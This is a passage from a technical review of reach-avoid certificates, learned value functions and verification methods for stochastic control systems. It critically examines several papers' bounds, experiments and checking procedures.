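The allowances are necessary because a polynomial can't jump from 1 to 0 at the edge of the goal, or be exactly 0 throughout an unsafe region unless it is 0 everywhere. By induction on k, R(s, k) exceeds Pₖ(s) by at most αₖ + β₁ + … + βₖ. If r is the lowest value of R(s, N) at any start, the agent therefore succeeds within N steps with probability at least

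r − α_N − (β₁ + … + β_N).

An optimizer can search for polynomials that maximize this bound. Mazouz and colleagues also give an infinite-horizon version, which adds one step, with no β allowance, after step k. Its conditions prove success within k + 1 steps, so it also has a deadline.

They also propose a *time-invariant* certificate that takes less computation, with a single polynomial R(s) and constants α and β, and claim that the probability of success is at least r − α − Nβ for any horizon N. This is false. In the original deterministic corridor, let R be 1 in cells 0 to 7 and 0 in cells 8 to 10. All the time-invariant conditions hold with α = β = 0, so the formula gives a success probability of 1 within one step from cell 7, but the agent needs seven steps.

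The induction fails at its first step because no condition makes R small in undecided states when no time remains. Requiring R ≤ α in those states would repair the proof but make the bound useless, because the starting states are also undecided and r could then be no larger than α.

The time-invariant bound does hold for an infinite horizon if β = 0 and the system almost surely leaves the undecided states eventually. Gaussian noise ensures this when the undecided region is bounded, as in the paper's examples. The finite-horizon figures for time-invariant certificates remain unproven, but they still show how the two methods compare in practice. The degree of the polynomial is in brackets:

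| System | Horizon | Time-invariant figure | Time-varying bound | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 20 | 0.89 (24) | 0.95 (10) | 0.96 |
| Aircraft, three variables | 30 | 0.70 (24) | 0.99 (6) | 0.99 |
| Temperatures in two rooms | 10 | 0.57 (12) | 0.81 (8) | 0.85 |
| Temperatures in three rooms | 10 | 0.05 (8) | 0.74 (6) | 0.82 |

The time-varying bounds are close to the simulated success rates, and they are higher than the time-invariant bounds in every row, even though the time-invariant formula gives bounds that are too high. The number of coefficients in a polynomial grows quickly with its degree, especially when there are many state variables, so several low-degree polynomials can be easier to find than one high-degree polynomial. The search for a time-varying certificate can still take longer. It took 1,124 seconds for the aircraft, compared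 with 406 for the time-invariant certificate, and in the worst case the computation grows with the cube of the horizon.

Mazouz and colleagues also compared their method with published results for an earlier finite-horizon certificate. With a horizon of 50 steps and polynomials of degree 8, their time-varying bound was 0.78 and the earlier method's was 0.37. The earlier method reached only 0.61 at degree 18.

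The results for one of their one-dimensional systems are less convincing. With the noise as written in the paper, the next state from a start at 1.8 has a mean of 1.35 and a variance of 0.1, so about 2% of runs jump over the goal, the interval from 0.7 to 1.0, on the first step. The unsafe set listed for the experiment covers only 3.0 to 3.3, so no condition limits R at states below 0.7. Some of these runs may therefore count as successes in the reported bounds, which go up to 1.0.

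### Conditions that are also necessary

A certificate proves that a system succeeds with probability at least p. If a search finds no certificate, the system may still succeed that often, unless the conditions for a certificate are also *necessary*, meaning that every such system has one. Bai Xue derived necessary conditions for discrete time in 2024. Cao, Xue, Žikelić and colleagues compare them with the older conditions.

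Xue's simplest certificate is a function h that is at least p at the starts, at most 1 in the goal and at most 0 in the unsafe set. In undecided states it must satisfy h(s) ≤ E[h(s′)]. If the system almost surely leaves the undecided states, such a function exists exactly when every start has a success probability of at least p. In that case the probability of success is such a function, since in undecided states it equals its average after one step. The assumption about leaving undecided states is essential because the corridor agent that moves back and forth between cells 4 and 5 satisfies the condition with h = 1 in both cells but never reaches the goal.

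Discounting removes the need for this assumption. The condition becomes

h(s) ≤ γE[h(s′)] in undecided states,

for some γ between 0 and 1 and a bounded h. As with discounted margins, the agent that moves back and forth can no longer have a positive h, because h would have to keep growing. Such a certificate always proves a success probability of at least p. It also exists for any single start whose true success probability is strictly above p. To construct it, count a success after t steps as γᵗ instead of 1 and take the average. This discounted probability satisfies the condition with equality and approaches the true probability as γ approaches 1.

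For finitely many starting states, the largest of the required discount factors works for all. Cao and colleagues note that it's still unknown whether a single discount factor γ suffices for a continuous set of starting states. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, answers the corresponding question in continuous time by proving that a polynomial certificate exists if the true probability is strictly above the threshold at every starting state. The theorem assumes a bounded safe set, a closed set of starting states, smooth boundaries, and noise that acts in every direction. Xue builds the polynomial from the discounted probability, which this noise makes smooth. But the theorem gives no upper bound on the polynomial's degree, so an unsuccessful search up to some degree doesn't show that the system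 is unsafe.

Cao and colleagues state all the conditions in their comparison for an infinite horizon. Most of them also imply a deadline, by arguments like those above:

| Certificate | Additional assumption | Guaranteed success within T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Safety forever, plus a nonnegative function W that falls by ε on average | None | p − W(x₀)/(εT) |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale, constant fall | The system never leaves the region where V is defined | The smaller of p and 1 − 1/(εT) |
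| Reach-avoid supermartingale, proportional fall | The system never leaves the region where V is defined | p − (1 − λ)ᵀ/δ |
| Undiscounted h | The system doesn't stay undecided forever | None |
| Discounted h | h is bounded | p − γᵀ |
| Undiscounted h, plus a function w that rises by at least h on average | w is bounded, with a range of D | p − D/T |

The certificate in the first row is the most restrictive, because it requires the system to stay safe forever with probability at least p, even after it reaches the goal. With Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set, this is impossible for any p above 0. Whenever this certificate exists, an undiscounted h exists too, but an undiscounted h can exist without this certificate.

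Reach-avoid supermartingales don't require the system to stay safe after it reaches the target, but the noise must not carry it out of the region where V is defined. Cao and colleagues note that a region with this property may be hard to find or may not exist. One remedy is to extend V beyond the region and require it to be at least 1/(1 − p) there, so that leaving counts as failure. Cao and colleagues also show that any reach-avoid supermartingale can be converted into a discounted h if the discounted condition applies only where h ≥ 0.

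The last certificate in the table handles waiting without a discount factor. If an agent waited forever in states with a positive h, w would eventually exceed its upper limit. Like the discounted certificate, this one exists for any single starting state whose success probability is strictly above p.

In one experiment, Cao and colleagues searched for polynomial certificates for a noisy two-dimensional system in a disc. The search based on permanent safety failed even for p = 0.15, while a discounted certificate proved p = 0.65. However, with γ = 0.9999, the discounted certificate's bound drops below 0.60 for any deadline shorter than about 30,000 steps. A smaller γ allows an earlier deadline but makes the certificate harder to find.

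The paper lists γ as 0.0009 for its next two examples. This must be a misprint, because the discounted conditions force h to be at most γ in undecided states, so p can't exceed γ, but the certified probabilities are between 0.6 and 0.9.

On a two-dimensional system from Žikelić and colleagues, neural networks with two layers of four units certified p = 0.8 with the discounted conditions but not with either kind of reach-avoid supermartingale. With eight units per layer, all of these certificates succeeded. The neural search never found a certificate for safety forever, although the polynomial search found one for the same system and p. A failed neural search is therefore only weak evidence that no certificate exists.

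## Learning reach-avoid probabilities by reinforcement learning

The value function can also be the probability of success. Let V(s) be the probability that the agent reaches the goal before the unsafe set when it starts in s and follows a given policy. Higher values are now better, and the certified starting states are those with V(s) ≥ p. An operator who accepts a 5% risk of failure sets p to 0.95, regardless of the running costs.

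Reinforcement learning can estimate this V because it is an expected sum of rewards. The agent receives 1 when it reaches the goal and nothing otherwise, and the episode ends in either set, so the average total reward is the probability of success. The Bellman equation is

- V(s) = 1 in the goal,
- V(s) = 0 in the unsafe set,
- V(s) = E[V(s′)] in every undecided state.

Suppose again that the corridor agent slips from cell 7 to cell 8 with probability 0.1 and otherwise walks home. V is then 1 in cells 0 to 6, 0.9 in cell 7, and 0 in cells 8 to 10. A threshold of 0.95 therefore selects cells 0 to 6.

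In earlier work, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, Huh and Yang (2020) developed a model-free method for estimating a related quantity, the highest probability with which any policy can keep a system safe. Each time the algorithm improves its policy, a Lyapunov function built from a safe policy limits the change. This produces a sequence of safe policies whose set of safe starting states grows until it converges. For systems with many state variables, Huh and Yang used a Lagrange multiplier to move the constraint into the objective of an actor-critic algorithm. The multiplier discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, so the argument that every policy in the sequence is safe doesn't automatically extend to this version. They tested their approach on simulated control tasks, including a reaching task for a planar robot arm.

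### Why a loop makes the equation ambiguous

As with signed value functions, the corridor policy that moves back and forth between cells 4 and 5 allows false solutions. The Bellman equation requires only that V(4) = V(5), so any value shared by the two cells satisfies it, although the true probability of success is 0. If a network starts with an output of 0.99 in both cells, training on the data will never correct the error.

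Following the equation for N steps shows when this can happen:

V(s) = P(success within N steps) + E[V(s_N), counted only if the agent is still undecided].

For a bounded V, the last term is at most the largest value of |V| times the probability that the agent has reached neither the goal nor the unsafe set after N steps. If the agent almost surely reaches one of these sets, this term vanishes as N grows, and the true probability is the only bounded solution. If the agent can stay outside both sets forever, the term may not vanish.

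Discounting removes the ambiguity, as it does for certificates. If V(s) = γE[V(s′)] in undecided states, then going around the loop gives V(4) = γ²V(4), so V(4) = 0. However, V is then the discounted probability, in which a success after T steps counts as γᵀ. A finite horizon also removes the ambiguity, because V can be computed backwards from known values at the deadline, but V then excludes successes after the deadline.

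| Start and policy | True probability | Undiscounted solutions | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Within 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3, walks home | 1 | 1 | 0.729 | 1 |
| Cell 7, walks home | 1 | 1 | 0.478 | 0 |
| Cell 4, back and forth | 0 | any number | 0 | 0 |

Exact discounted and finite-horizon values never exceed the true probability of success, so if either value is at least p at a starting state, the agent succeeds from there with probability at least p. But with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, only cells 0 and 1 pass this test, although the agent that walks home succeeds from cells 0 to 7. Of three 2026 methods that deal with the ambiguity, one assumes there are no loops, one adds the remaining time to the state, and one uses discounting.

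### Learning the undiscounted probability

*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, from October 2026, learns a solution to the undiscounted equation for a fixed policy. Its method, PVF, records transitions from a simulator and moves a network's output for each state towards a target. The target is 1 in the goal, 0 in the unsafe set, and the network's own estimate for the next state otherwise. PVF needs no model of the system or description of the noise, which may be unbounded.

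The paper assumes that the agent almost surely reaches the goal or the unsafe set from every state. It doesn't prove that training converges, and the learned estimate of the reach-avoid probability can be too high. If the learned function violates the Bellman equation by at most η in every state outside these two sets, the errors add up, and the total error can be as large as η times the expected number of steps until the agent reaches either set. For a task that takes 500 steps, an accuracy of 0.01 requires η to be at most 0.00002.

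The assumption fails in the paper's first example, which uses Li and colleagues' one-dimensional system from 2024 but makes the noise up to eight times as strong. From any x above 5, the state moves right forever, even if the control and the noise both push left at full strength, so the agent never reaches the target or the unsafe set. The equation doesn't determine V for these states, and an error in their values spreads to other states in proportion to the chance of ending up in this region.

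The example shows why probabilities are useful. If the noise always pushed right at full strength, the controller could never reach the target from outside, so a worst-case analysis cannot certify any state outside the target. But with random noise of standard deviation 1, a controller that always pushes left at full strength succeeds from x = 0.8 more than 99% of the time.

Two larger tests compare PVF with Li and colleagues' worst-case method, using the same policy for both methods. In a drone race with 12 state variables, one drone must overtake another whose acceleration is uncertain. In the other, a one-legged robot called Hopper must reach the 50-metre mark without falling while random disturbances change its velocity. To find the true outcomes, the experimenters simulated 4,000 runs from each of 1,000 states and calculated a 99.5% confidence interval for each state's probability of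 success. They counted a state as successful if its whole interval was at or above 0.99, and excluded the fewer than 4.5% of states whose intervals straddled 0.99.

In the drone race, PVF accepted fewer failing states than the worst-case method. A stricter threshold for the worst-case method removed this advantage but raised its false alarm rate above 6%. For Hopper, the worst-case method's median rate of wrongly accepted states was about 4% higher than PVF's, and PVF had almost no false alarms. Failing states that the worst-case method accepts are real errors, because its exact value function would accept only states that succeed against every disturbance. But its false alarms may be correct by its own standard, since a state can succeed in 99% of runs and still fail against the worst disturbance. PVF was also slower, taking about 8.5 hours for Hopper compared with 6 minutes for the worst-case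 method.

A further experiment removed the goal from Hopper's training target, so the network learned only from falls. It then rejected every state, including the 23.6% that were successful. The loop problem helps explain this. Without a goal, any multiple of the probability of never falling, including zero, satisfies the equation, and the only fixed labels in the data are zeros. Zero may also be the correct answer, since a robot exposed to noise forever may be certain to fall eventually.

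The learned probabilities also served as a *shield*, which switches from a fast policy to a more cautious backup policy when the backup's predicted chance of success at the next state drops below 0.99. Over 11 sets of 100 runs at the noise level used in training, Hopper travelled 6 metres without falling in 97.2% of runs with the shield and 90.8% without it. With a third more noise, the rates were 91.0% and 83.1%.

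The paper attributes the gap between 97.2% and 99% to differences between the states seen in training and those the fast policy visits. The shield's rule could cause such a gap even with exact probabilities. Suppose a step makes the robot fall with probability 0.01 and otherwise leads to a state from which the backup policy always succeeds. The average chance of success after the step is 0.99, so the shield permits it. After ten such steps, the probability that the robot has fallen is 0.10.

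### Adding the remaining time to the state

*Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (August 2026) uses a deadline to avoid this ambiguity. It adds the remaining time to the state, makes the goal and the unsafe set absorbing, and gives a reward of 1 at the deadline if the agent is in the goal. The agent can receive at most one reward, so discounting is unnecessary and the expected reward is exactly the probability of success by the deadline. In practice, the episode ends when the agent enters either set, so the program has to give the reward when the agent reaches the goal. Unlike PVF, the method also searches for the policy with the highest probability of success.

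In continuous time, the best achievable probability v(τ, x) with time τ remaining satisfies a differential equation in the undecided states:

∂v/∂τ = max over u of { f(x, u)·∇v + ½ tr(σσᵀ∇²v) }.

The left side is the rate at which extra time improves the chance of success. On the right, f is the system's average motion under control u, and σ describes the noise. The boundary values are again 1 in the goal and 0 in the unsafe set. The paper replaces the jump at the edge of the goal with a smooth rise inside it, which can only lower the probability. It then proves that the discrete-time value converges to the equation's unique solution as the time step shrinks. The proof applies to the exact values and does not show that the network's training converges.

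Training starts with an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, TD3, and gradually adds penalties to the critic's loss for violating the differential equation and the boundary values. A corollary bounds the trained critic's error in terms of these violations. Subtracting this error bound from the critic's value would give a lower bound on the learned policy's probability of success, but the error bound contains an unspecified constant, and the paper doesn't calculate it for any experiment.

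The bound would also be hard to make small. The corollary bounds the largest violation in terms of the average by assuming that the violation can't change too quickly from state to state. A narrow peak of height m then extends over a distance proportional to m in each of d dimensions, so it adds only about m^(d+1) to the average. In the paper's main experiment, which has eight dimensions, halving the guaranteed maximum would require an average violation 512 times smaller.

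A one-dimensional test shows that a learned value function can be wrong even when its average violation of the differential equation is small. A particle subject to random noise tries to reach x = 2 within 2 time units and can move at a speed of up to 1. From x = 0, its best chance is about 63%. Training on the differential equation alone failed in six of ten runs, even though the violations were no larger in those runs than in the successful ones. The failed runs converged to nearly trivial value functions. For example, a function that is almost 0 everywhere and rises steeply just beside the target satisfies the equation at nearly every sampled point. TD3 and the combined method both found a good policy in all ten runs. The combined method's probability estimates were about as accurate as those from the four successful equation-only runs, while TD3's were less accurate.

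The task in the main experiment is to steer a simulated car into a controlled drift without leaving the road or spinning out. The state has seven variables plus the remaining time. The convergence theorem doesn't directly apply because it requires noise in every state variable, and one of the seven, the road's friction, stays constant during an episode. An outer program used a language-model coding agent to adjust the penalty schedule between training rounds.

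After 15 million updates, the probability estimates had a mean squared error of 0.0657 for TD3 and 0.0586 for the combined method, measured against simulated drives of the closed-loop system. TD3 was more accurate near the states it usually visited, but the combined method was more accurate far from them. The combined method's typical error was still 0.24, which is too large to distinguish a 99% chance of success from an 80% one.

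### Discounting and compensating for it

Pan and colleagues look for the cheapest policy that succeeds with probability at least p. In their May 2026 work, a *reach-avoid probability certificate* is any bounded function that doesn't exceed the true probability of success at the starting state. The discounted probability is one example, but it is hard to learn from, because the agent gets no signal until it reaches the goal. They therefore propose another equation, in which low values are good:

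V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ g(s), γE[V(s′)] } }.

The function h equals M in the unsafe set and −M elsewhere, for some constant M > 0. The function g equals −M in the goal and is positive elsewhere, where it can grow with distance to the goal to guide the agent. The update is a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point. Pan and colleagues prove that whenever V(s) is negative, the agent succeeds from s with probability at least −V(s)/M.

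This bound is never better than the discounted probability. Both −V/M and the discounted probability are 1 in the goal, but in the unsafe set −V/M is at most −1, while the discounted probability is 0. In undecided states, both equal γ times their average at the next state, except that −V/M can't fall below −g/M. This floor is negative, so it can't raise −V/M above the discounted probability. A chance of entering the unsafe set therefore lowers −V/M more than the discounted probability.

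For the corridor agent that slips from cell 7 with probability 0.1, the true probability of success is 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the discounted probability is 0.43, and −V/M is 0.36 if g is at least M outside the goal.

To undo the discounting, Pan and colleagues divide −V/M by a *compensation factor* φ, the average of γᵀ over successful runs, where T is the arrival time. In the corridor, φ is 0.9⁷, or 0.478, and the ratio is 0.75. They describe the ratio as a training aid, not a certified bound. With exact values, however, it would be a lower bound on the true probability, because −V/M is at most the discounted probability, which equals φ times the true probability.

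But the algorithm learns φ from recorded successes, and underestimating φ makes the ratio too high. With γ = 0.999, a success after 3,000 steps has a φ of 0.05, so an error of 0.02 in −V/M changes the ratio by 0.4. In a loop from which the agent never succeeds, φ is undefined and the network has to extrapolate. If its output there is close to zero, a tiny error in V can produce a high estimated probability of success. The compensation thus brings back some of the ambiguity that discounting removed.

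In states where the ratio is at least p, the algorithm reduces the cost and also tries to raise the probability of success. In all other states, it tries only to raise the probability. Pan and colleagues claim that the policy almost surely converges to a local optimum, but they give only a proof sketch, for finitely many states and actions. The result also concerns the objective with the compensated ratio, so it doesn't show that the final policy succeeds with probability p.

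They tested the algorithm on simulated robots with p = 0.5, adding noise to the actions of the two walking robots. With the same amount of training, the max-min equation led to far more successes than the discounted probability, although it gives a weaker bound:

| Task | Success with the discounted probability | Success with the max-min equation | Average cost | Lowest cost of a competing method |
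|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, navigation | 45% | 78% | 61.5 | 73.6 |
| FixedWing, aircraft | 47% | 88% | 36.8 | 44.2 |
| Safety Hopper | 32% | 94% | 43.2 | 56.9 |
| Safety HalfCheetah | 44% | 80% | 42.7 | 51.4 |

The costs partly reflect the success rate, because a successful run stops adding costs when it reaches the target, while a failed run adds them for the whole episode. The choice of p also affects the result. In Safety Hopper, the robot hardly moved when p was 0. Values between 0.1 and 0.7 led to high success rates at moderate cost, and values of 0.8 or more greatly increased the cost but improved success only a little.

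These success rates are averages over runs, so they don't show whether runs from each state with a ratio of at least p succeed with probability at least p. Pan and colleagues compared estimated and true probabilities only on FrozenLake, a small grid game, where compensation brought the estimates from the discounted equation much closer to the true values.

### When a value function is already a certificate

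An exact value function V can also yield a proof that the agent succeeds with probability 1. Abate and colleagues (May 2026) give the agent a reward of 1 for each step it spends in a suitable set U, and prove that W = 1/(1 − γ) − V is then a supermartingale certificate. For a reach-avoid task, U is the part of the goal in which the agent stays forever. The theorem covers any task that temporal logic can express, such as visiting two places again and again while avoiding a third.

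It assumes the following:

- All runs start in a known set of states that the agent never leaves.
- The agent almost surely reaches U from every state in that set.
- The expected time to reach U is at most H̄ from every state where W has to fall.

Outside U, the agent earns nothing until it arrives, so V(s) is the average of γ^τ V(s_τ), where τ is the arrival time. After one step, the same future reward is one step closer, and the value has risen on average by (1 − γ)E[γ^(τ−1) V(s_τ)]. On arrival the agent earns at least 1, so V(s_τ) ≥ 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of γ^(τ−1) is at least γ raised to the average of τ − 1. W therefore falls on average by at least

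(1 − γ)γ^(H̄−1)

per step. If the agent stays in U after arriving, V(s_τ) is 1/(1 − γ), and the guaranteed fall increases to γ^(H̄−1).

Finding the part of the goal that the agent never leaves can be difficult, so Abate and colleagues also propose a reward that depends only on the task. For reaching a goal and staying there, this reward amounts to a cost of 1 per step until the agent has settled, with discounting only during those steps, which is the corridor's original cost function. The guaranteed fall is then γ^H̄, or 0.478 for γ = 0.9 and H̄ = 7, while the smallest actual fall in the corridor is 0.531.

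They tested both rewards on a 20-by-20 grid with walls and holes, where each move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight tasks, they chose one policy that succeeds with probability 1 and one that doesn't, calculated the value functions exactly, and checked the certificate conditions in every reachable state. The certificates were valid for all the policies that succeed with probability 1 and for none of the others. The PRISM model checker independently confirmed the success probabilities, which ranged from 2% to 83% for the other policies, so an invalid certificate doesn't distinguish a policy that usually succeeds from one that rarely does. The tests confirm the theory, but PRISM can already solve problems this small without a certificate.

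The theorem shows that every policy that meets its assumptions has a certificate among its value functions, but it does not show that a trained policy meets those assumptions. It also does not apply to a critic that only approximates V. As in Tan and colleagues' theorem, a critic error of up to ε can change the apparent fall over one step by 2ε, so the fall is certain only if 2ε is smaller than the guaranteed amount.

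If the agent stays in the goal, the guaranteed fall for γ = 0.99 and H̄ = 100 is 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 100. The critic's error must therefore be below 0.185 in every state, or about 0.2% of the scale. No other γ allows a larger percentage for this H̄. The percentage shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/H̄, so longer tasks need a more accurate critic.

As with signed value functions, an inaccurate critic can still be used to prove success if the critic itself satisfies the certificate conditions. Here, the conditions must hold in every state of a set that the agent never leaves. If they don't, the problem may be with either the policy or the critic.

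## Checking a learned value function

The certificate conditions for a critic must hold at every state in a continuous region, but training uses only a finite sample of states. Checks range from a proof for all states to an alarm that goes off after the certificate has failed. The stronger checks need an accurate model of the system and more computing time.

### Why a small training error proves little

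Tan and colleagues tested their threshold on CartPole, a standard simulation in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The reward is 1 for each safe step, so high values are good. The usual measure of a critic's quality is its *temporal-difference error*, the average squared amount by which it violates the Bellman equation. They added two measures, both estimated from sampled states:

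- *Validity* is the share of states in which h = V − 50 meets the conditions for a control barrier function. It must be negative in unsafe states, and wherever it is zero or positive, some action must keep at least 90% of its present value.
- *Coverage* is the share of states with h ≥ 0, which the function accepts as safe.

Neither measure is enough alone, since a function that rejects every state is perfectly valid but useless.

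They compared a plain network with modified ones. One modification limits the network's output to the range from 0 to 100, which contains all the exact values. Another adds a loss that pushes V towards 0 in sampled unsafe states. Ordinary training hardly covers these states because the episode ends as soon as the agent enters one. The table gives averages over five training runs. Its last column follows from the two columns before it, because a state can violate the conditions only if the function accepts it:

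| Network | Steps balanced, out of 500 | Temporal-difference error | Validity | Coverage | Violations among accepted states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 493 | 2.43 | 0.476 | 0.767 | about 68% |
| Limited output | 500 | 2.09 | 0.752 | 0.477 | about 52% |
| Extra loss on unsafe states | 465 | 0.96 | 0.603 | 0.595 | about 67% |

The network with the extra loss has less than half the training error of the one with limited output, but it is less valid. Even the network that balances the pole perfectly violates the conditions in about half the states it accepts. Not all of these violations are dangerous, because a sharp fall between two safe values also breaks the 90% rule. Tan and colleagues report that combining the two modifications gave the best result on every measure except coverage. Starting the training episodes from more varied states enlarged the accepted region.

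The comparison is also slightly unfair to the networks with limited output, because they had to pass a stricter test. For these networks, h is the number the network computes before squeezing it into the range from 0 to 100. Tan and colleagues claim that this change of scale preserves the barrier property, but it doesn't preserve the 90% rule. If V falls from 99 to 94.1, V − 50 keeps 90% of its value, while the unsqueezed number falls from 4.6 to 2.8 and keeps only 60%.

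### Overriding unsafe actions

A barrier function can protect a policy that was not trained for safety. Tan and colleagues use the critic Q(s, a), which estimates the value of taking action a in state s, as an *action filter*. The filter accepts the policy's proposed action if its Q is at least 50, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q. The filter needs no model of the system because Q already includes the value of the next state. The rule is a little too permissive because Q also includes the reward for the current step, so an action with Q = 50 leads to a state with a value of about 49.5, just below the threshold.

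They applied the filter to a policy that pushes the cart left or right at random. Episodes lasted 9.4 steps on average with the plain network as the filter, and 21.3 with either of the other two networks in the table. A random policy without a filter typically lasts about 20 steps from CartPole's standard starting states. The same networks balance the pole for 465 to 500 steps when they choose every action. Choosing the better of two actions requires only that their values be in the right order, while filtering also requires them to be on the correct side of 50.

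The more valid networks made better filters, but no variant kept every episode safe. Tan and colleagues say this is because sampling gives only statistical evidence of validity.

They also trained filters for three simulated walking robots from recorded data, again to protect a random policy. For two of the three robots, recordings of random behaviour produced better filters than expert or mixed recordings. A filter has to detect danger in the states the policy visits, and a random policy visits states that experts avoid.

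### Proving the conditions with a network verifier

A neural-network verifier takes a network and a claim about its outputs. It either proves the claim for every input in a region or returns a *counterexample*, an input for which the claim is false. For networks built from piecewise-linear units, this problem is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time probably grows exponentially with the network's size. Verifying a whole flight directly would require a copy of the controller for every step. A certificate avoids this because its conditions concern only one step at a time.

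Mandal and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to certify their docking spacecraft. The spacecraft moves in a plane, so its state consists of two coordinates and two velocities, and its speed limit falls as it approaches the target. Before certification, they trained controllers of several sizes and simulated each on 4,000 flights. A controller with 32 neurons in each of two layers always docked but obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of flights. One with 64 neurons per layer had no failures, but the simulations don't prove that it would succeed on other flights.

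They then trained a controller and a reach-while-avoid certificate together, using *counterexample-guided training*. The networks train until they meet the conditions at all sampled states. Marabou then searches for a state that violates them. If it finds one, the program adds nearby states to the training data and trains again. Adding several nearby states makes the network less likely to correct only the counterexample. The loop ends when Marabou proves that no counterexample exists, or after 12 hours.

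On its own, this loop produced only one certificate in 25 attempts on starting squares between 2 and 10 metres wide, and that was for the smallest square. Mandal and colleagues therefore *filtered* the certificate by hard-coding its value as −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe set, so the network only has to learn values for the remaining states. The condition on unsafe states then holds by construction. The verifier must still prove that no step from an accepted state leads into the unsafe set, and that each step outside the goal either lowers V enough or reaches the goal.

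Filtering worked for squares up to 6 metres wide. For larger ones, Mandal and colleagues had to compose several certificates into a chain:

| Width of starting square | Certificates in the chain | Fastest time | Mean time | Successful attempts at the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1 | 1.2 hours | 1.9 hours | 5 of 5 |
| 6 m | 1 | 1.0 hours | 1.8 hours | 2 of 5 |
| 10 m | 2 | 1.8 hours | 3.0 hours | 5 of 5 |
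| 14 m | 3 | 2.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 5 of 5 |
| 18 m | 4 | 3.6 hours | 4.4 hours | 5 of 5 |
| 22 m | 5 | 5.7 hours | 7.7 hours | 5 of 5 |

Composition extended the certified area from 36 to 484 square metres. The times assume that five attempts run in parallel at each stage and that the next stage builds on the first to finish, so the total computing time is several times larger. The networks were also small, with 20 neurons per layer in the controller and 30 in the certificate, compared with 256 per layer in Du and colleagues' networks.

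Numerical precision is a further concern because the certified decrease is only 10⁻⁷ per step. Marabou used the optimizer Gurobi as its back end, and Gurobi by default accepts constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶. Unless the settings are stricter, this tolerance could hide a violation as large as the decrease. A larger ε would make the proof more robust.

### How fine a grid has to be

Another kind of proof divides the state space into cells, tests one point in each, and limits how much the certificate can change within a cell. The limit comes from *Lipschitz constants*. Suppose V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance, and one step of the controlled system multiplies the distance between two states by at most L_f. The decrease V(s) − V(s′) then changes by at most

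K = L_V(1 + L_f)

per unit of distance. In d dimensions, the corners of a cell of width w are w√d/2 from its centre. If V falls by at least ε + Kw√d/2 at the centre, it falls by at least ε everywhere in the cell.

Suppose training achieves a decrease of 2ε at every centre. The cells may then be no wider than

w = 2ε/(K√d).

Take ε = 0.01, L_V = 1 and L_f = 1, so that K = 2, and a region that is 1 unit wide in every direction:

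| State variables | Cells per axis | Total cells | Time at a million cells per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | under a millisecond |
| 2 | 142 | about 20,000 | 0.02 seconds |
| 4 | 200 | 1.6 billion | 27 minutes |
| 6 | 245 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ | 7 years |
| 12 | 347 | about 3 × 10³⁰ | about 10¹⁷ years |

Halving ε doubles the number of cells along every axis. That multiplies the total by 16 with four variables and by 4,096 with twelve.

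A uniform grid wastes computation where V decreases much more than required. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) describes the adaptive procedure now standard for neural certificates in random systems. It starts with large cells and bounds the network's output over each one, using Lipschitz constants and *interval bound propagation*, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. If the bounds are too loose to show whether a cell satisfies the conditions, the program splits the cell. If a cell certainly violates a condition, its states become counterexamples for training. This reduces the work in easy regions, but the number of cells can still grow exponentially with the dimension.

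Checking a steep function this way requires closely spaced test points, and a large terminal cost makes a value function steep. Suppose Du and colleagues' critic rises from 11 to 2000 over 10 centimetres beside an obstacle. Its slope there is about 20,000 per metre, so K is about 40,000 if L_f = 1. Even if V falls by 1 more than it has to, every point in that region must be within 0.025 millimetres of a tested one. The condition applies only below the threshold, so only part of the steep region needs checking.

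Reach-avoid supermartingales have the same difficulty, since V has to rise from 1 at the start to 1/(1 − p) at the unsafe set. If the two are one metre apart and p = 0.999, the slope is at least 999 per metre somewhere. The LogRASM certificates of Badings and colleagues (2025) instead store the logarithm of V, which has to rise by only 6.9. The decrease condition still applies to the average of V, so a verifier has to bound the average of the exponential of the stored function, but the Lipschitz bound no longer applies the steepest slope of V to every cell.

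### Certifying the neighbourhood of one state

A robot about to take off doesn't need a proof for the whole state space, only for states near its own. Li and colleagues developed such a local check in their 2024 work on signed value functions. They simulate the learned policy from the present state without disturbances and record the controls. They then bound how far any other run with the same controls can stray from the simulated one, if it starts within a distance r of the same state and its disturbances have size at most D. After t steps, the distance is at most

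L^t·r + (1 + L + … + L^(t−1))·M·D,

where L limits how much one step magnifies differences between states and M does the same for disturbances. If all states within this distance are safe up to some step t and in the goal at step t, every start in the ball of radius r succeeds within t steps. The certificate therefore comes with a deadline.

This proof doesn't depend on the critic's accuracy. A poor policy makes the certified set smaller but doesn't invalidate it. The guarantee applies only to a robot that replays the recorded controls. A robot that runs the policy again at each step may react to a disturbance in a way the bound doesn't cover.

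The ball grows quickly if L is large. With γ = 0.95, the condition for a continuous value function requires L to be below 1/0.95, or about 1.05. At that limit, a ball of radius 0.1 grows to 0.22 in 15 steps and 0.47 in 30, the horizons used for the drone race and the highway task, even without disturbances. The gate in the drone race has a radius of only 0.3 metres, so the bound leaves little room for disturbances.

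A tighter version replaces the ball with a set that follows the system's equations more closely. It then finds the worst safety or goal margin in that set using *second-order cone programming*, a kind of convex optimization. This takes longer than the Lipschitz version, but Li and colleagues report that both can run at least ten times per second, fast enough to repeat during operation.

In both tasks, some starts in the learned set led to failure, but Li and colleagues' policy succeeded from every tested start in the set certified by cone programming. Policies from other methods had success rates between 88.5% and 99.5% from the same states. The certificate shows only that suitable controls exist, so a competent policy may still fail to find them. Flights with real Crazyflie drones from certified starts also succeeded, although the other drone's acceleration was uncertain.

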